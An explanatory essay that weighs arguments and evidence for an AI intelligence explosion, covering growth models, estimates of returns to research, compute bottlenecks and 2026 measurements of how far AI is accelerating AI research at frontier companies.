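The same progress can look linear or exponential depending on how it is measured. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one, and a player rated 800 points above has odds of about a hundred to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises in a straight line while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Forethought sees no clear answer as to which of these describes the program's progress. Chollet's claim that science advances in a straight line raises the same difficulty,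 since it depends on what he counts as a unit of progress.

It is also unclear whose intelligence the equation describes. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems using aids such as tools. If *I* stands for techne, better thinking raises it only as far as the available tools allow, which is Chollet's point that intelligence is situated.

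One way to avoid the problem is to measure an AI by how much research it can do. An AI with a score of 10 would do as much research as ten human researchers. The assumption that effort equals intelligence is then true by definition, and the only dispute left is how much research it takes to add the equivalent of one more researcher. Forethought describes recent models that do something similar, multiplying the computing power available to an AI by how efficiently the AI uses it. It warns that these models describe a "labour explosion", in which the supply of research work grows, and leave out any improvement in the quality of that work.

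An intelligence explosion doesn't require an upward curve on any scale. Forethought gives the example of AI research that follows its old path at ten times the speed, which would be fast enough to count as an explosion even if the path were a straight line. To rule out this kind of explosion, Chollet would have to show that AI can't make the line much steeper.

### How long each turn takes

Bostrom's equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI company improves its models in steps. It has to design a successor, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Forethought calls the time this takes the "generation time" and argues that it has been neglected.

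If the gains of the AI whose recalcitrance falls as it improves take effect only once a year, its intelligence goes from 1 to 2 after one year, then to 6, 42 and 1,806 in the years that follow. This is still extraordinarily fast, but it no longer reaches infinity at the end of the first year. Forethought proves that growth can be unbounded in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

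Ray Solomonoff described such a process in 1985. If AIs doing research doubled the speed of computers in two years, they would then think twice as fast and could finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. In practice, some step would eventually stop getting shorter. But even if no doubling could take less than a month, computers would still become about 4,000 times faster each year for as long as the doublings lasted. A minimum doubling time therefore rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but not an intelligence explosion.

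Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into a modern counterpart of Bostrom's equation. He asks whether a small improvement in AI leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next cycle. Suppose an improvement could make later research 12 percent more productive, but testing and other delays halve this gain to 6 percent. If the same improvement makes further progress 4 percent harder, the ratio of the gain to the added difficulty is 6/4, or 1.5, and the improvements grow from cycle to cycle. If it makes progress 8 percent harder, the ratio is 0.75 and they shrink.

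No particular level of intelligence marks the point where the ratio passes 1. The ratio could pass 1 before anyone noticed AI research accelerating, and research could also move very fast with a ratio below 1 if companies kept adding chips and staff. The ratio can fall again as discoveries get harder, which would end the explosion. Burtsev measures capability by how cheaply an AI can complete a fixed set of tasks, and says this is a local measure, not a universal scale of intelligence.

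His model also applies to an industry in which no single AI reaches crossover. Suppose there are only two companies, and each gain at either one leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at that company and 0.5 times as large at the other. Neither company's improvements would sustain themselves alone, but across both companies, each gain would lead to further gains totaling 1.2 times its size. The leaks that Hanson expected to keep competitors close together could then help start an explosion across the industry.

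More computing power and more researchers can speed up this amplification only to a point. If the ratio is 1.5 and a new generation takes six months, an extra gain can grow by at most half every six months, however much the companies spend. To go faster, they would have to develop each generation faster or raise the ratio.

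## Would bottlenecks hold self-improvement to a steady pace?

Chollet's main evidence for a steady pace comes from science. Science improves itself, because each discovery gives scientists new tools and ideas for the next, but he thinks it advances at a constant rate. He made this case in a blog post, *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), five years before the essay that Yudkowsky answered.

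According to the figures he cites, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then grew about tenfold in 50 years. Computers became about a million times faster after 1960. But he doubts that anyone understood physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, and thinks physics may have advanced slightly less in those 50 years than in the previous 50.

To explain this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and a random effort requirement between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort, and each makes the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that those points allow. On average, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet concludes that discovery gets exponentially harder, which cancels out the exponential growth in resources and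 makes progress linear.

His numbers don't support that conclusion. The running total goes from 801 to 1,111 to 1,357, so it grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, and four times the effort produces twice the knowledge. Exponentially growing effort would therefore still produce exponentially growing knowledge, at half the rate, until most of the valuable discoveries had been made.

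The same pattern supports Chollet's argument better when the researcher is a self-improving AI with a fixed amount of hardware. If the AI works faster in proportion to everything it has discovered, its growing speed and the growing difficulty cancel out exactly, and it makes progress at a constant rate. In 2012 Chollet predicted slower progress than this, because he assumed that each discovery would be worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is a half, all the AI's discoveries together are worth only twice the first, and it soon stagnates. He allowed that progress might look exponential at the start if there were enough big discoveries to make.

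Steady progress is possible, but whether it happens depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Chollet chose random values for his simulation because he had no data.

### World output and badly run science

In his answer for MIRI, Yudkowsky first replies that world output has grown exponentially. He thinks a single glance at a graph of the world economy refutes Chollet's claim that no complex system in the real world does so. Such growth also means that people have kept up the supply of everything the economy needs or found a way around each shortage. Otherwise, he says, the world would have run out of wheat in 1200.

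World output is a good counterexample to Chollet's general rule. It is weaker evidence about how knowledge grows, because an economy can also grow by adding workers and machines.

The very long record is more helpful to proponents. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the growth rate has risen over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. More people had more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. This loop didn't settle into linear growth, though it took an extremely long time to get going and weakened in the twentieth century, when richer families began to have fewer children.

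Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot" and wouldn't expect a single unified agent to have the same problem. He also concedes that physicists may be running out of things to discover, which is close to Chollet's explanation.

If bad institutions fully explained why research is getting harder, it should be getting harder mainly where bureaucracy is heaviest. Figures that Thorstad collects allow a rough test. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Yudkowsky's explanation could account for a good part of that decline. But between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields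 fell by 15 percent.

Computer chips are a harder case for him, because chip makers compete fiercely and have strong reasons not to waste money. Yet Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that the research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteen-fold, which means the industry had to double its effort roughly every ten years. Thorstad argues that using AIs wouldn't solve this, because the difficulty comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it. Copies of one AI model also need organising, as Anthropic found when its agents lost track of their work on Fermat's Last Theorem.

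But in the chip figures, each doubling of effort still produced around five doublings in the number of transistors per chip, so "ideas get harder to find" doesn't settle the argument.

### When does growth speed up?

Recent proponents use a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. As Ord presents it, the yearly gain in technology is:

δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for some researchers repeating or obstructing one another's work. If it is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 62 percent. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, each time technology doubles, the same researchers can sustain only half the previous growth rate.

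With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows. But suppose AIs do all the research and A measures how efficiently they use computing power. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AIs. The larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the increased difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, slows if λ is smaller, and stays exponential if they are equal. This is Bostrom's equation with a specific rule for how difficulty rises.

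Researchers often combine the two exponents into r = λ/β, which puts the threshold at 1. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* states the test more plainly: if we double the research effort on AI algorithms and keep the same chips, does the quality of the algorithms at least double?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work through a case on each side of the threshold in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed set of chips starts out running one AI, which writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the AI's efficiency doubles and the chips can run two AIs. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in the slowing case, and one and a half times as many in the accelerating case.

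| Doubling of efficiency | AIs at work | Slowing: papers needed | Slowing: months taken | Accelerating: papers needed | Accelerating: months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The AIs in the example don't duplicate one another's work, so λ is 1, and r is about 0.63 in the slowing case and 1.71 in the accelerating one. If the accelerating pattern continued without limit, infinitely many doublings would happen within eight months.

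Growth below the threshold can still be fast for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson think the best systems were already improving at roughly that rate from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. If r is 3 instead, the same four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

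### Estimates on both sides of the threshold

An early argument for acceleration came from the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggested in 2010 that a 10 percent gain in intelligence would probably lead to a gain of well over 10 percent in the next generation. His only example was that Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person couldn't, though Chalmers thought the difference in their design abilities was relatively small. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. The example also doesn't show that the difference was small, since designing a computer is a good reason to think Turing's abilities were far above average.

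Eth and Davidson have more to go on. They take most of their figures from Epoch AI, which compared how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how much practice a program needs) | 1.6 |
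| Solving logic puzzles with true-or-false variables | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last estimate is their own and is the roughest. The typical algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 percent. They put the most weight on the estimate for image recognition because that field is closest to modern AI, but the estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. It also measures how efficiently a developer can train a system, while the argument about AI workers depends partly on how efficiently a developer can run one.

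Eth and Davidson then adjust for things these figures leave out. Improvements in training combine with improvements in how models are run, which might double r. New capabilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, might double it again. Their best guess is then about 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if the supply of chips stays fixed. Each adjustment is about as large as the gap between the measured values and the threshold, so their conclusion depends on judgement at least as much as on data. They call an explosion "at least decently likely" and say nobody can be confident either way.

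*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent estimate, using another research team's central values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. These make r about 1.39, so each doubling would take about three-quarters as long as the one before. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Jones assumed that λ was at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. The higher figure may include some progress that came from something else, such as yearly increases in computing power.

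### Can researchers replace chips?

AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress. Suppose software improves fourfold in a year, or two doublings, while the research staff doubles once. If the staff caused all the improvement, r is 2. If the extra chips caused half of those doublings, r is only 1, and if they caused more than half, an explosion with a fixed supply of chips would slow down. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the same problem, noting that all progress in the model comes from thinking, when large experiments probably matter too.

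Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Suppose the two count equally, and a company multiplies its researchers by 100 without buying any chips. If the elasticity is 2, its effective research effort rises about 30-fold. If the elasticity is 0.5, research effort almost doubles, and no number of extra researchers could more than double it.

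When the elasticity is above 1, the outcome still depends on whether λ exceeds β. When it is below 1, growth can keep accelerating without limit only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu think that is implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

The estimate uses 27 yearly observations of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The resulting elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which suggests that researchers and computing power are good substitutes.

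But the largest models also grew. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as big as the best ones, each test has become more expensive even though computing is cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu count near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, they get an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

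Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The staff counts don't separate researchers from salespeople, and some of the pay data comes from job postings. For research computing, Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run is the same throughout their data, so the data can't show what happens when that number changes. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is doubtful because adding the size of the largest models to the calculation completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right thing to count.

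The disagreement is about whether small and medium-sized experiments are enough or researchers have to work near the frontier. Eth and Davidson expect better software to ease the shortage of computing power by letting each experiment use less of it. If someone could train a model of GPT-3's size on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. But this doesn't help if researchers have to work near the frontier, because the same software makes frontier models more powerful too, and testing something comparable takes as large a share of the company's chips as before.

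Researchers can also run small experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, but a fixed skill at extrapolation only multiplies the number of useful experiments by a constant. To escape the bottleneck, AIs would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Eth and Davidson give some reasons to think they could. For example, AIs might catch design flaws before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. But Eth and Davidson also worry that past researchers may have found many easy improvements because each new generation of chips let them try things nobody had tried at that scale. With a fixed supply of chips, those easy improvements would stop appearing.

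A bottleneck can also leave room for a lot of progress. If computing power accounted for only a tenth of research effort in the example with an elasticity of 0.5, extra researchers could raise that effort almost tenfold. Growth would never accelerate without limit, but AI could still make nearly ten years of progress in one year. Companies are also unlikely to stop buying chips just when AI can do their research.

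### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad makes the most systematic case against an explosion and gives five reasons for doubt:

1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Showing that such growth is physically possible isn't enough.
2. Good ideas get harder to find, as they have in medicine, farming and chip design.
3. One bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm can run faster and the rest can't, the algorithm as a whole can become at most ten times faster.
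4. Physical limits get in the way. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

In *rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend a weaker hypothesis than the one Thorstad attacks. It requires only a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research, not sustained growth.

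Most of Thorstad's reasons do lose force against the weak hypothesis. If each round of improvement makes the next one 5 percent harder, a hundred rounds make it about 130 times as hard, but ten rounds make it only about 1.6 times as hard. Thorstad accepts that falling research productivity may not be a severe threat to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. A bottleneck that limits the speed-up to tenfold would rule out a thousandfold one but still permit an intelligence explosion. The physical limits on chips matter less if the improvement comes from software. The growth model also avoids much of the fifth objection, because it counts workers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AIs, even if none is more intelligent.

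Both hypotheses need strong evidence, but a smaller claim needs less of it. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put a 60 percent probability on a software explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into one. Such a speed-up would be far from infinite growth, but it would contradict Chollet's view that AI will leave the pace of progress much as it was. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but a short burst of dangerous progress credible.

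Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend faster growth directly, using estimates of r like those in the table. A reader found mistakes in their draft's numbers. The draft gave a 90 percent confidence interval of 0.082 to 2.42, when the lower end should have been 0.82. It also gave r for linear programming as 1.51, but the reader found a central estimate of 1.077 in the source. Kirk-Giannini agreed that there were two errors and explained that he had mistakenly taken a figure from a more complicated model instead of the simpler calculation he trusted more. Both central estimates remain above 1 with the reader's figures, but 1.077 is so close to that threshold that a small change in the method or the data could put it below 1.

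### How short can a generation get?

When r is above 1, the growth model reaches infinity in a finite time. With Li and colleagues' values, and software initially improving at a rate that would double it every four and a half months, this takes about 17 months. Nobody expects that to happen, and the usual interpretation is that some other limit must slow growth before then.

A minimum generation time, even of a second, prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time. Ord proved in August 2026 that such growth requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Halving it with every turn of the loop, as in Solomonoff's example, is quick enough. But if the first turn takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the first 100 turns take more than five years, and the total time grows without limit as turns are added.

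The size of each gain matters little. Runaway growth is impossible with a fixed generation time, however large the gains. It can happen with small and shrinking gains if the generations get short enough, provided the gains still add up to an unlimited total. Ord took the term "generation time" from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions. Yudkowsky had already used chain reactions to make a related point against Chollet, that the slow growth of familiar systems is weak evidence about a fast one. Investing money and setting off an atomic bomb both involve feedback loops, but the neutrons in a bomb complete theirs far faster than a human neuron fires.

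Progress can be faster than exponential without running away. Ord gives the example of an AI whose ability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If that pattern continued for a year, its ability would grow about 310-fold, compared with about threefold at a steady 10 percent a month. Growth would keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity. Jones's model excludes this kind of growth, because anything faster than exponential runs away in it. Li and colleagues get a similar result to Ord's from a model in which each improvement takes a fixed time to come into use. In that model, growth is faster than exponential when r is above 1, but it never runs away, however short the delay.

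Generation times vary widely. An AI can rewrite the program that directs its own work in seconds, while training a large new model takes months and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of useful changes unless the slower parts improve too. Eth and Davidson think training could get much shorter. After a 30-fold gain in efficiency, a company could make its next training run three times shorter and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. Ord agrees that generation times could fall by a large factor, but he expects each to reach a minimum.

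He thinks an explosion might then go through several phases. Growth starts out exponential at the pace of human research. As AIs take over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth speeds up. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. It levels off as the AIs approach some limit on their ability.

In the third phase, a bottleneck would hold self-improvement to a steady rate of growth, much as Chollet expects, but that rate could be very high. Suppose each round of self-improvement makes AI software 10 percent better. If a round takes a month, the software improves about threefold in a year, less than the fourfold that Eth and Davidson estimate for recent human-led progress. If a round takes a week, the software improves about 140-fold in a year.

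People living through the second phase might not recognise it in time. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer would have to see to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth, assuming the observer knows the starting pace and sees every improvement as it happens. If each improvement adds 10 percent and λ exceeds β by 0.39, then by their formula the observer would need to see about 29 improvements to have a 5 percent risk of error. By then the software would be about 16 times better, and roughly 11 of the model's 17 months would have passed. They present such numbers as illustrations, not forecasts, and a real observer would know much less. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training.

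## How much is AI already speeding up its own improvement?

If Chollet is right, speeding up one part of AI research will speed up the whole much less, because the other parts will limit it. Researchers who write code ten times as fast will spend more time waiting for experiments to finish or for someone to decide what to try next, and AI systems will improve at about the old pace. Proponents expect AI to improve faster as it does more of the research. People outside the AI companies could begin to check these predictions in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how they use their own models and an independent group spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research.

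### What the 26 percent counts

Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic released the figure with its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways for the public to track how far AI is building its own successors. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method.

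Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude hadn't reached AL5 on any of the work Anthropic measured, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of it.

Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader chose the level. So an Anthropic model judged how much Anthropic's models had done, and the result depends on how the company divided the work into tasks.

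Even a perfect count of tasks wouldn't measure the rate of progress. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take up 26 percent of researchers' time, and Claude now does them instantly. If the other 74 percent takes as long as before, research goes at most 1.35 times as fast. It might not speed up at all if those tasks weren't delaying the rest of the work. The speedup could also be larger than 1.35 times, because Claude helps with most of the remaining work too.

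Proponents take the trend seriously because, by the same arithmetic, the limit on the speedup rises from tenfold when AI does 90 percent of the work to a hundredfold when it does 99 percent. Chollet in effect predicts that the last few percent will be very hard to automate.

AI's share of the work can also grow without saving anyone time. In an earlier Anthropic survey, staff reported that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude was work they wouldn't have done otherwise. Some of it was exploratory research that may lead to discoveries but wouldn't have been worth doing by hand, and some was extras such as interactive charts.

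### Eight times as much code

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, by Anthropic's figures, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said AI had raised their output about fourfold.

In a July note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, Thomas Kwa tried to estimate how much extra research the extra code represents. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding became instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as much research, which would need only twice as much code. Eight times as much code therefore doesn't fit the idea that other work is a strict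 bottleneck, unless much of the code is wasted or needlessly long.

Kwa also tried a standard economic model in which code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If coding took up half of the original time, research output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. All his models give a gain of more than twofold, but they assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A commenter reports a different experience, which Chollet would expect, of testing more product ideas for less money but finding good ones about as often as before.

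Staff estimates don't settle how much AI is speeding up its own improvement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because few people answered it and partly because people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's own trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it, yet believed it had made them faster. Newer models seem to speed programmers up, according to a February progress report from METR (2026).

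### An intern with uneven skills

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers write code faster and run more experiments than before. People still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI believes that its agents are speeding up research meaningfully, but it expects overall progress to rise by less than the gains in coding and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

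Its agents are also much better at some parts of the job than at others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, and 79 percent of those that involve checking on training runs. But they fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to inference (running a model after training). If an advance in AI needs all these kinds of work, people still have to do whatever the agents can't. The agents also need chips, and the researchers who use them most run up computing bills of $23,000 a day.

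Uneven skills like these fit Chollet's comparison with a factory, since work would pile up wherever the agents are weak. But output can still grow while work piles up. Suppose a laboratory used to have ten ideas a month and test all ten, and now has thirty and tests twenty. Its backlog grows by ten ideas a month, even though it runs twice as many tests as before.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

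The best evidence on pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of the company's models for the work.

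METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR compared growth in that score since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Measurement | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
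| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one year. That is a clear acceleration, but it falls short of an intelligence explosion.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has risen by 90 percent and AI caused 80 percent of that rise, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old value. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate the same figure and say it puts Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, which some of them wrote.

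Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it for containing confidential information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The guess of 80 percent depends on reasons that METR could not publish.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the unpublished version that METR read, the company's best guess was slightly under twofold, and it thought the true figure was probably lower. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version. How close the speedup is to twofold matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling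 that is plausibly due to AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models had plausibly crossed their early warning threshold by July.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at the test scores of released models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Only the scores of unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

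### An acceleration before the automation

AI progress had already sped up once, when AI did little of the companies' research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI could complete began to grow 40 percent faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with companies' greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

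So a new method can nearly double the pace of progress without a self-improvement loop. That speedup doesn't explain METR's result, because METR's earlier period starts in March 2024 and already includes almost all of the faster growth. Anthropic's recent doubling came on top of that growth. But the speedup does show that one good idea could easily produce an acceleration that looks like a feedback loop for a year or so.

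In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found the earlier speed-up on only three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies hadn't focused their recent training on that kind of work. Progress may therefore have sped up most on the kinds of task that companies train for, though Epoch had too little early data on WeirdML V2 to be sure.

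METR sees two possible explanations for why Anthropic's figure is higher than the one for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would hide some of Anthropic's progress in the wider comparison. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest update on public models, that the tests are becoming less useful.

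### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Capabilities depend on training compute and on how well the software uses it. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth in capabilities. If that growth doubles while compute's contribution stays the same, software's contribution has to triple, from half of the old growth rate to one and a half times it. If software used to supply two-thirds, its contribution has to rise 2.5-fold. Because nobody knows exactly how large the speed-up is, Cotra uses a range of two- to threefold.

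Improving software also takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, labour has to increase by the square of the gain in software, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI speeds them up about twelvefold, though METR's warning about staff estimates applies to this figure too.

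On this estimate, shortages elsewhere cancel most of the benefit of the extra labour, as Chollet would predict. But the pace still doubles, whereas he expected AI to leave it roughly unchanged. The calculation can't show how strong the bottlenecks are, because Cotra assumed their strength to reach the figure of ten. If labour matters more than experiments, researchers could have doubled the pace with a smaller speed-up.

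### Could the loop sustain itself?

Doubling the pace of research doesn't have to lead to further acceleration. A better programming language, for example, might double the pace once and never increase it again. An explosion requires further acceleration, unless the initial speed-up is very large.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan and many others, argues that the feedback loop of AI improving AI could become strong enough to overcome both diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They argue that only thousands of people now do frontier AI research, while automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Those AI researchers would help build better successors, which would enlarge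 the effective workforce again.

Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the pioneers call an explosion far from certain and list limited computing power and slow training runs among the things that could prevent one. In one of their scenarios, though, a year's worth of advances happens in weeks.

The best-known counter-estimate comes from Ramez Naam, the futurist who doubts that large numbers of agents will bring dramatic gains. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), published a day before their paper, he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that companies have to spend exponentially more resources to keep progress going, because each advance is harder to find than the last. Some of the help AI gives researchers may therefore only offset the growing difficulty.

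In Burtsev's model, a loop that can just sustain itself has a strength of 1. On that scale, Naam's estimate puts today's loop between 0.1 and 0.2. An improvement of 10 points would then lead to a further 1 to 2 points, and those to another 0.1 to 0.4. Together, the later gains would add only 1.1 to 2.5 points to the original 10.

Naam also argued that AI progress showed no signs of acceleration. METR's report, published less than six weeks later, is strong evidence against this claim, at least for Anthropic. It is weaker evidence against his main estimate, because METR measured the speed of progress, while Naam was asking whether one gain leads to the next. He had said that he could be wrong, that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the debate needed better data.

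The most useful analysis of what METR's data mean for this question comes from Tom Davidson of Forethought, although he doesn't mention Naam. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three links:

- **Better AI supplies more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to, because about two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have produced a surprisingly large increase in labour.
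- **More labour adds to total research effort.** He thinks this link is slightly stronger than he did before. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, so a shortage of chips doesn't cancel the gain completely. It could still limit progress to several times today's pace.
- **More effort produces better AI.** He revised this link upwards a little too, because some of the recent speed-up seems to have come from progress getting easier.

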